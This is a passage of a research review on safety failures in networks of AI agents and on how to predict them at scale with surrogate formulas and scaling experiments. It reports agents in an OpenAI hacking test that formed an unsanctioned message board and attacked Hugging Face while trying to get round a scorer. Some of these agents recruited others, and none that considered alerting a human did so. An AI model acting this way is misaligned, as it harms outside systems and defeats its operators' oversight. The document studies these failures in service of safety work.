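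The market and the platform differed in more than size, so comparing them does not isolate its effect. The platform's agents all ran OpenAI models, so whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would stay resistant there was not tested. Of the models named for the market, only GPT-4o also ran on the platform, and it was already vulnerable in the market. The agents' work also differed, since those on the platform had users' private data, long histories and a public forum as well as things to trade. An agent that resists instructions hidden in a product listing could also still believe three other agents that vouch for one another.

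In another experiment, Huang and colleagues found that a capable model can fail with only one other agent present. A buyer and a seller, both running GPT-5.1, negotiated over coffee beans worth $4 each to the seller and $8 to the buyer. In 1,000 negotiations without special instructions, every outcome was good for both sides. The researchers then gave buyers odd strategies that a language model had derived from Wikipedia articles, such as citing an invented treaty that capped the price. Some sellers accepted less than $4 a bean. Both conditions had the same number of agents, so the strategies must explain the difference.

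To measure the effect of size, researchers would have to run the same attack on the same models, with the same channels and histories, in groups of different sizes. They could have done this for the self-spreading message by repeating the test with all of the platform's agents.

### Open platforms

An open platform can change size much faster than a company's own network because anyone may be able to add agents to it. Microsoft Research mentions an agent-only social network that attracted tens of thousands of agents within days of launching and quickly filled with spam and scams.

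This shows that such failures happen among tens of thousands of agents, but not how common they are. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know what share of posts were scams and what share of agents acted on them. They would also need to know how many agents belonged to the same operator, because a thousand accounts controlled by one person are closer to one attacker than to a thousand.

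### The network that OpenAI had not planned

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later gave three outside researchers access to the agents' messages and transcripts. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

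OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant them to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them ended up sharing an unsanctioned message board. Between 8 and 13 July, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs had this flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how the scorer worked.

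Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out the answers they were supposed to find, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to get around a check that apparently did not exist. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran the same unreleased model, and they had based their belief on the same paper, so their errors were far from independent.

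### How the group grew

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board. Only 23 more posted in the next three hours, bringing the total to 76. In the early stages of an epidemic, the second three hours would have brought more new cases than the first. Many more agents joined after OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, so growth seems to have depended on the supply of new agents as well as on anything the members did. Messages stayed on the board after their authors' runs had ended, so new agents could learn from agents that were no longer running.

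The attack spread faster. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were involved when one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Within hours, participation had risen above 90 per cent among agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly.

The share of agents that attacked depends heavily on which agents one counts. Wijk and colleagues give the number launched only as "tens of thousands", so the last two rows use assumed totals.

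| Agents counted | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| On the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |
| All agents on the board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| All agents launched, if there were 20,000 | 20,000 | 3.5% |
| All agents launched, if there were 90,000 | 90,000 | 0.8% |

None of these figures gives the chance that an average agent would join such an attack. Agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for help, so those on the board were not a random sample. The transcripts cover only agents that used the board, so nobody can compare them with agents that had similar tasks but never found the board.

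It is also unclear how much of the spread was due to persuasion. Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify why 100 agents joined in the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. It listed interest in the scorer as a reason for 97 agents, a direct assignment from another agent for 25, and a wish to help the group for 21. The researchers had no time to check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they had the same problem and had just learned of a possible solution. An epidemic model fitted to the number of attackers would count all of these cases as transmission.

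Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that its task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

### Roles and habits

About ten hours after one agent started the board, another agent with the same task but a larger budget arrived, received the first agent's notes and took over much of the coordination. It sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that led back to this coordinator. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 per cent.

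The network developed a hub, but it was not a simple star network. The coordinator's share of all assignments fell from about 20 per cent on 9 July to 5 per cent on 11 July, as other agents became more active. A different agent took a leading role in the attack, and many agents specialised in one part of it.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity then fell sharply. This is weak evidence that removing hubs disables such a network, because many other agents stopped as well and the attack had produced little of use to the agents.

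Some agents acted as recruiters, persuading others, mostly ones with little budget left, to run experiments that could give the group information but would probably make the recruited agents fail their own tasks. A lone agent would have no reason to run an experiment whose result arrives only after its run has ended, so this kind of work needs a group, though perhaps only a small one.

Habits spread more slowly than the attack. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and nobody used it. Five hours later, a second agent created one, apparently on its own, and received its first message about five hours after that. A third mailbox appeared about eight hours after the second, and an agent copied it within minutes. By 13 July, about 19,500 messages had used mailboxes. Counting mailboxes alone would have suggested that the habit began to spread with the first one. As in Liu's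 control experiment, apparent contagion may only be similarity between copies of one model.

The agents also developed rules for shared work. They could ask others to hold off or veto a plan, and one agent dropped a plan to email a real person after another objected. But an agent with a riskier plan allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents adopted signatures, but one acted on a signed message without checking it.

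### A topology nobody tested

The agents were designed to have no links between them. The largest eigenvalue of a graph with no links is 0, so every model of spread would predict that a compromise stays with the first agent, however many others are running. Testing that design would have meant testing one agent at a time, which could not have revealed how 1,200 of them would work together. The argument that deployed systems are small also fails here, because each of these systems was supposed to contain a single agent.

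A small test of the real environment could also have missed the problem. Suppose that 3 per cent of agents would look for others and use a message board. A test with six agents would have about a 1 per cent chance of including at least two of them, while a launch of 30,000 would include about 900. A larger launch can therefore produce a network by including more of these agents, even if no agent behaves differently. The calculation assumes that agents act independently, which they no longer do once a board exists and becomes easier to find.

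More than one group of agents communicated this way, so the network did not depend on one unusual agent. An earlier group was already using a message board on 26 June. OpenAI erased its messages on 6 July, but by 8 July agents in the new runs had started communicating again, first on one board and five hours later on the main one. Deleting the messages removed what the agents had shared but not their tendency to look for one another. Wijk and colleagues add that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards.

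### What one case can establish

One occurrence disproves a claim that something cannot happen. Operators can no longer assume that agents started separately will stay separate, or that a claim is safe to act on because several agents confirm it. These failures occurred on a live platform with over 100 agents and among about 1,200 agents in a much larger launch.

These cases show very little about how often such failures occur. If a single trial ends in failure, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from 2.5 to 100 per cent. Microsoft Research does not state how many times it tried each attack. The OpenAI incident led to an investigation, but a similar launch in which the agents stayed apart would have attracted no attention. Estimating a failure rate would require counting both the known incidents and the launches that went well.

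We also can't tell from these cases whether size was the cause, because neither included a smaller group under the same conditions. The OpenAI incident has several other possible explanations. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI had trained the unreleased model to be more persistent than many others and to work more closely with other agents. The usual safeguards were off for the test, and OpenAI had noticed agents trying to get around restrictions since May. Many agents also had impossible tasks, and some had enough budget to run for days. Ten agents of this kind might have cooperated just as readily, and agents running a different model might not have started cooperating even in a group of a thousand.

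The investigators could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their transcripts, so their record of the main board is nearly complete up to 13 July. But because the transcripts were so long, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, and this model had also run about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. The message counts are therefore more reliable than the accounts of why agents acted as they did.

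Researchers could separate the effect of size from the other explanations by giving the same agents the same tasks in sealed environments of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, each with a message board already in place. If the same share of agents joined an attack in all three, a larger launch would be more dangerous mainly because it has more agents to find the board and carry out the attack. If the share rose with group size, agents would also be responding to the size itself.

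## Predicting a large network from small measurements

Running the same agents in groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 would show the effect of size, but the largest runs take most of the money. Itkin estimates that one run with a thousand language-model agents can cost tens of dollars and take tens of hours. A less expensive approach is to measure how a single agent responds to what it reads, fit a simple formula to the responses, and use the formula to simulate as many agents as needed. Flint and colleagues did this for one game, using a table of choices. Itkin developed the idea into a general procedure and gives a criterion for when it should work.

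### Seven steps from one agent to a simulated network

Itkin's main example is EconAgent, a simulated economy in which each household is a GPT agent that decides every month whether to work and how much to spend. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Classify the system by what each agent perceives and how much of the past affects its decisions. EconAgent's households all react to the same economy-wide signals, such as inflation.
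2. Check that the outcome of interest depends on the agents' behaviour. EconAgent reproduces Okun's law, a link between unemployment and output, with a correlation of −0.918. Households that toss a coin to decide whether to work give −0.998, so matching this outcome proves nothing about the agents.
3. Give the language model the system's own prompts for a range of situations, and record a few hundred to a few thousand decisions.
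4. Fit a formula with few parameters to these decisions. EconAgent needs two S-shaped curves, one for work and one for spending, with 12 parameters in total.
5. Calculate from the fitted curves how far the prediction error can fall as N grows.
6. Simulate the system at sizes spaced by a constant factor, going far beyond the original size.
7. Compare the result with the published one at the original size, and check whether the error changes with N as the first step predicted.

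In a safety test, the check in step 2 would catch failure measures that rise with N only because more agents can fail, such as the share of runs with at least one failure.

Step 3 is easiest when the prompt doesn't grow with the network, as in Flint and colleagues' game. With De Marzo and colleagues' opinion lists, a researcher would also have to measure responses to long lists.

Fitting the formula costs very little. Itkin paid $0.44 for 3,000 decisions from a DeepSeek model and $0.67 for 6,000. For EconAgent, 1,000 to 2,000 decisions were enough if the formula used at least four features of each situation. With fewer features, extra decisions didn't help.

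The fit uses only individual decisions, so the collective outcome is an independent test of the method. Itkin tested it on the Phillips curve, a link between unemployment and wage inflation. EconAgent's published correlation is −0.619. The closest surrogate gave −0.665, but surrogates of related models under the same prompt gave −0.78 and −0.84. The method recovered the direction and rough strength of the link, but the exact value depended on the model. With a shorter prompt, the correlation strengthened from −0.34 with 20 agents to −0.61 with 500, so a small test would have understated it.

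### What each agent perceives

The simplest surrogate replaces the whole population with one average agent. According to Itkin's criterion, what each agent perceives decides whether this is valid.

If all agents react to one shared signal, they differ only by individual chance. The average of N independent deviations has a spread proportional to 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of agents halves the error.

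If each community of agents has its own signal, everyone in a community misreads it in the same way, and adding members doesn't cancel the error. A system with five communities has only five independent misreadings, whether it has 50 agents or 5,000. Beyond a certain point, the system's overall error falls only if the number of communities grows.

If agents react only to their neighbours, the error depends on the graph and may not fall at all. Itkin tested this on Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents in which news of a party originally reached 13. In the surrogate, the news reached about 7 agents when each had four acquaintances, 11.4 with six, and 19 with ten. It reached all 25 when every informed agent could talk to everyone. Itkin didn't have the town's real network of acquaintances, so the good match at six is weak evidence for the fitted response. The differences between these results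 show how much the prediction depends on knowing the graph.

### The size at which improvement stops

Agents can also misread a signal independently of one another. These private errors cancel out completely only if the response is close to linear.

Suppose agents would work 95 per cent of the time if they all read the signal correctly, but half read it too high and half too low. If the response were a straight line, the first half might work 102 per cent of the time and the second half 88 per cent, averaging 95. But nobody can work more than 100 per cent of the time, so the real curve flattens. If the two halves work 99 and 85 per cent of the time, the average is 92. This three-point bias remains however many agents there are.

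Let m be the average deviation that the misreadings cause in an agent's response, and v the variance of that deviation. The average over N agents then has a bias of m and a random spread of √(v/N). The two are equal when

N* = v / m²

Below N*, most of the error comes from chance, and adding agents reduces it. Well above N*, the error stays near the size of m. In the example, the deviations are +4 and −10 points, so m is −3, v is 49 and N* is about 5. With a straight-line response, m is 0 and the error keeps falling as agents are added. The formula applies to private misreadings. If all agents read exactly the same signal, they are all at the same point on the response curve, and its shape doesn't matter.

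Itkin calculated N* for the two EconAgent curves. The spending curve is nearly straight, with an N* of about 25,000. The work curve flattens strongly, with an N* of about 29, and its error stayed near 0.018 from N = 100 to N = 3,200. With these values, the formula gives an error of 0.035 for 6 agents and 0.022 for 24. A researcher who assumed the error would keep falling as 1/√N would predict 0.002 for 2,400 agents, but the true figure would be about 0.018.

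The value of 29 is imprecise, because reading N* off the simulated errors instead of using the formula gives about 140 for the same data. Itkin attributes the difference to an approximation. An N* of 140 would imply an error of about 0.023 at N = 100, so the flat error fits 29 better. N* ranged up to about 100,000 across the other models Itkin tested, so it has to be measured for each model.

### Two refuted predictions

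Before the test, Itkin made five predictions for each curve. All five held for spending, but two failed for work. Private misreadings should have averaged out as N grew, but they didn't. The floor for community signals should have fallen by a factor of 4 between 5 and 80 communities, but it fell by a factor of only 1.93.

Itkin traced both failures to the curve's shape, which gives a factor of about 2.0 for the second failure. This explanation came after the results, so its good fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. In a later test on 13 sets of decisions from models by five companies, the central predictions about shared and community signals held for every set except the one from GPT-4o mini, the smallest model.

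The criterion comes from a preprint by a single author, who tested it on economic and social simulations, including epidemics and traffic, but not on attacks. The tests of N* compared one average agent with a population of simulated agents that used the same fitted curve. They show when averaging works, but not whether thousands of running language models would behave like the curve.

### Safety tests sorted by what agents read

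Itkin did not classify safety experiments, so the following table applies the criterion to their published designs.

| Setting | What each agent reads | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Erisken and colleagues' shared chat | Every message | Shared signal |
| Complete graphs of Yu and colleagues and of Abedini and colleagues | Every other agent's answer | Nearly a shared signal |
| De Marzo and colleagues' opinion lists | Every other agent's opinion | Nearly a shared signal, but the response changes with list length |
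| Gu and colleagues' random pairs | One new partner at a time | Private signals |
| Microsoft's forum | Posts that votes and comments made more visible | Shared if all agents see the same ranking |
| Yu and colleagues' chain, cycle, tree and star | A few fixed neighbours, except at the star's hub | Neighbour-only |

A forum with a personalised feed would be closer to the community case. Itkin found this in OASIS, a social media simulation, where the error vanished when everyone saw the same ranking but did not fall below a certain level when feeds were based on users' interests.

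A shared signal makes a network easier to predict but doesn't make it safer, because an attacker who can write to the shared channel can reach every agent. The surrogate needs separate formulas for attackers and honest agents, because averaging them together would represent a single determined attacker as a slight tendency in every agent.

If agents interact only with their neighbours, a researcher can still simulate the network by modelling each agent with its own neighbours instead of averaging. This takes little computing power, but the researcher must know the graph for every round, which is difficult if the agents choose their own links.

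Outbreaks cause a further problem, because small errors can grow along with them. Suppose that a surrogate adds an error of at most ε in each round, and that each round multiplies the existing error by at most L. Itkin shows that the error after T rounds is then at most

ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1)

With L = 0.5, the accumulated error never exceeds 2ε. With L = 1.5, the early growth rate in *Agent Smith* when transmission is certain, it can reach 113ε after ten rounds, so an error of 0.1 percentage points per round could become about 11 points. This is an upper limit, but it means that a surrogate is least reliable when an attack is spreading quickly.

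### Surrogates compared with running models

*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) tested how well surrogate formulas predict the opinions of language-model agents. The data included 9,455 published runs in which 32 agents revised their opinions over eight rounds. Adding the neighbours' opinions to the formula improved predictions of an agent's next opinion in all 16 combinations of model, question type and test, but it improved forecasts of the group's average opinion less reliably.

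In one case with Llama, which Itkin picked because the reversal was so clear, including the neighbours' opinions lowered the error score for individual predictions from 0.183 to 0.145. But it raised the error in the group forecast from 0.421 to 0.531, on a scale where opinions run from −1 to 1. A formula in which agents ignored one another had a group error of 0.171. A surrogate that predicts individual agents well can therefore be wrong about the group, partly because a simulation has to use its own earlier predictions as input.

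Itkin also ran new groups of 16, 32, 64 and 128 agents for three rounds. The forecast error didn't fall consistently as the groups grew, and Itkin writes that none of these studies identifies a 1/√N decline or a floor. Experiments with running models therefore haven't yet confirmed the criterion's main prediction about size. The surrogates had the same amount of training data at every size, so if the error stopped falling, the cause could be a poor fit rather than the interactions. Itkin recommends varying the amount of training data separately from N.

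Light Society, which Itkin also describes, made a more direct comparison at large N. It varied the share of language models replaced by small neural networks from 0% to 100% in a 10,000-agent network. A similar test with attackers would be strong evidence for using surrogates in safety work.

A surrogate can also fail because nobody measured the situations that matter. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studied 17 agents on a circle. At each step, an agent read a description of the others' relative positions and chose to move forward, stay or move back. The researchers fitted one surrogate for each of three ways of describing the positions, and all three passed tests on artificial arrangements left out of the fitting.

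Two of them then failed a check that their training data covered the arrangements that interacting agents produced. The third wrongly predicted that agents would stay put in some of these arrangements. After a revision, it gave better average predictions for 44 new runs, though not for every outcome. A surrogate for a large network has the same problem if the network reaches situations that never arise among six agents.

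The format of the description also mattered. In runs where their moves drew them together, GPT-5.4 mini agents always lined up if they read a short numerical summary and never did if they read a histogram. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents showed the opposite result when each move was larger. If a developer switches from full messages to summaries as a network grows, the agents' responses can change for reasons unrelated to size.

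### What a fitted response leaves out

Some limits remain even if a surrogate fits its training data well, and memory is the easiest to quantify. Itkin measured how DeepSeek's attitudes depend on past interactions and found that all earlier interactions together had 47 per cent of the weight of the latest one, with nearly all of that coming from the most recent few. A formula can include a short history like this, but a complete table quickly becomes impractical. Extending the memory in Flint and colleagues' game from five encounters to ten would raise the number of possible memories from 1,365 to about 1.4 million. Neither approach covers an agent that finds a malicious instruction in a file saved weeks earlier.

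Agents with tools can take actions that nobody listed in advance. OpenAI's agents, for example, set up a message board, which a surrogate that can only accept or reject messages could not have done.

A fitted surrogate also leaves out deliberate strategy, because its formula responds the same way however an opponent adapts. A surrogate fitted to Huang and colleagues' ordinary coffee negotiations would have predicted no losses, but some sellers lost money once buyers used odd tactics.

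Rare actions can be absent from the training data. If an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 decisions, a sample of 2,000 decisions has an 18 per cent chance of including it. A network of 1,000 agents making 100 decisions each would produce about ten cases.

Extreme outcomes can also depend on something outside the agents. Itkin fitted surrogates to traders from TwinMarket, a simulated stock market known for occasional very large price changes. In a simple market, the surrogates reproduced the traders' habits but almost no extreme price changes. These appeared only when Itkin increased how much each trade moved the price, which can't be inferred from the agents' decisions.

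### A scaling experiment

Surrogates can suggest what to expect in a large network, but only experiments with actual agents can support extrapolation. The design below would provide that support for one model, one attack and one kind of network. It tests four network sizes, each four times as large as the previous one.

| N | Attackers, constant number | Attackers, constant share |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
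| 24 | 1 | 4 |
| 96 | 1 | 16 |
| 384 | 1 | 64 |

Trends are easier to see when the number of agents, N, increases in large steps. An error that falls as 1/√N halves each time N quadruples, so it soon becomes clear if the error stops falling. Between 6 and 10 agents, it would fall by only 23 per cent, which is easy to mistake for chance.

The topology should come from the same family at every size, for example random networks in which each agent has four links. The experimenters also have to state whether they hold communication constant per link or per sender, because Niu and colleagues show that this affects the reproduction number. Even at the same reproduction number, the number of links affects how often outbreaks become large. In their simulations with total communication fixed per sender and a reproduction number of 1.2, the share of outbreaks that became large ranged from 15.8 to 28.2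 per cent. Results published without such details, like those of G-Safeguard's transfer test, are hard to extend to larger networks.

The model, instructions, prompt format and computing budget per agent should stay the same. Runs should continue until the answers stop changing, so that the attack has time to cross the largest network.

A third arm would repeat the constant-share arm with changing membership. In each round, newcomers with empty memories would replace one in six members. Attackers would replace attackers and honest agents would replace honest agents. This would keep the share of attackers constant, so any difference from the fixed network would come from the turnover. Another version could let newcomers inherit memory from existing agents.

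The experimenters would use the results for 6, 24 and 96 agents to predict the failure rate for 384, with a range, and publish the prediction before running the 384-agent network. An outside archive should record the date. Itkin committed each set of predictions to the project's own repository together with the corresponding results, so the repository's history can't show which came first.

The prediction should also beat a simple rule, such as assuming the same failure rate at 384 agents as at 96. Simple rules can be hard to beat. In one of Itkin's tests with a Qwen model, a formula that used only an agent's current opinion had less than a quarter of the error of a more detailed formula that included the network.

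If the prediction succeeded with fixed membership but failed with turnover, tests on small, fixed networks would be a poor guide to changing networks, even at the same size. Success in every arm would support extrapolating somewhat beyond 384 agents under similar conditions, but it would provide little evidence about another model or an attack that works differently.

### How many runs a rare failure needs

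The failure rate can be above zero even when a test finds no failures. If the true rate per run is p, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 independent runs is (1 − p)^300. This chance is 5 per cent when p is 0.0099, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives approximately the same bound. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent with the same confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

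The 300 runs have to be independent. Agents in the same run influence one another, so three runs of 100 agents don't count as 300 independent runs. Repeating one question at temperature 0 also adds little information, so the runs should use different tasks.

The bound also applies only to the size tested. Suppose that 300 runs with six agents produce no failures, and that agents fail independently. A failure rate of 1 per cent per six-agent run is still possible, and at that rate 47 per cent of runs with 384 agents would contain at least one failure. Runs at the smallest size therefore can't replace runs at the largest, even if they produce no failures.

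The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. One run by Ezaki and colleagues took 1,700 model calls for 17 agents, which limited them to six starting arrangements per condition. Six runs without a failure would leave a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of 39 per cent on the failure rate. The six-agent experiment by Niu and colleagues used 426,942 tokens (units of text) for 420 decisions, or about 1,000 per decision.

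With 300 runs per size and ten rounds per run, the experiment above would need about 4.6 million responses, three quarters of them at the largest size. At the prices Itkin paid for short decisions, they would cost about $500 to $700. Agents that read long messages and use tools cost far more. If a thousand-agent run costs $30, which is within Itkin's estimate, 300 runs cost $9,000. Doing only 100 runs at the largest size would halve the total cost, but the upper bound at that size would rise to 3 per cent.
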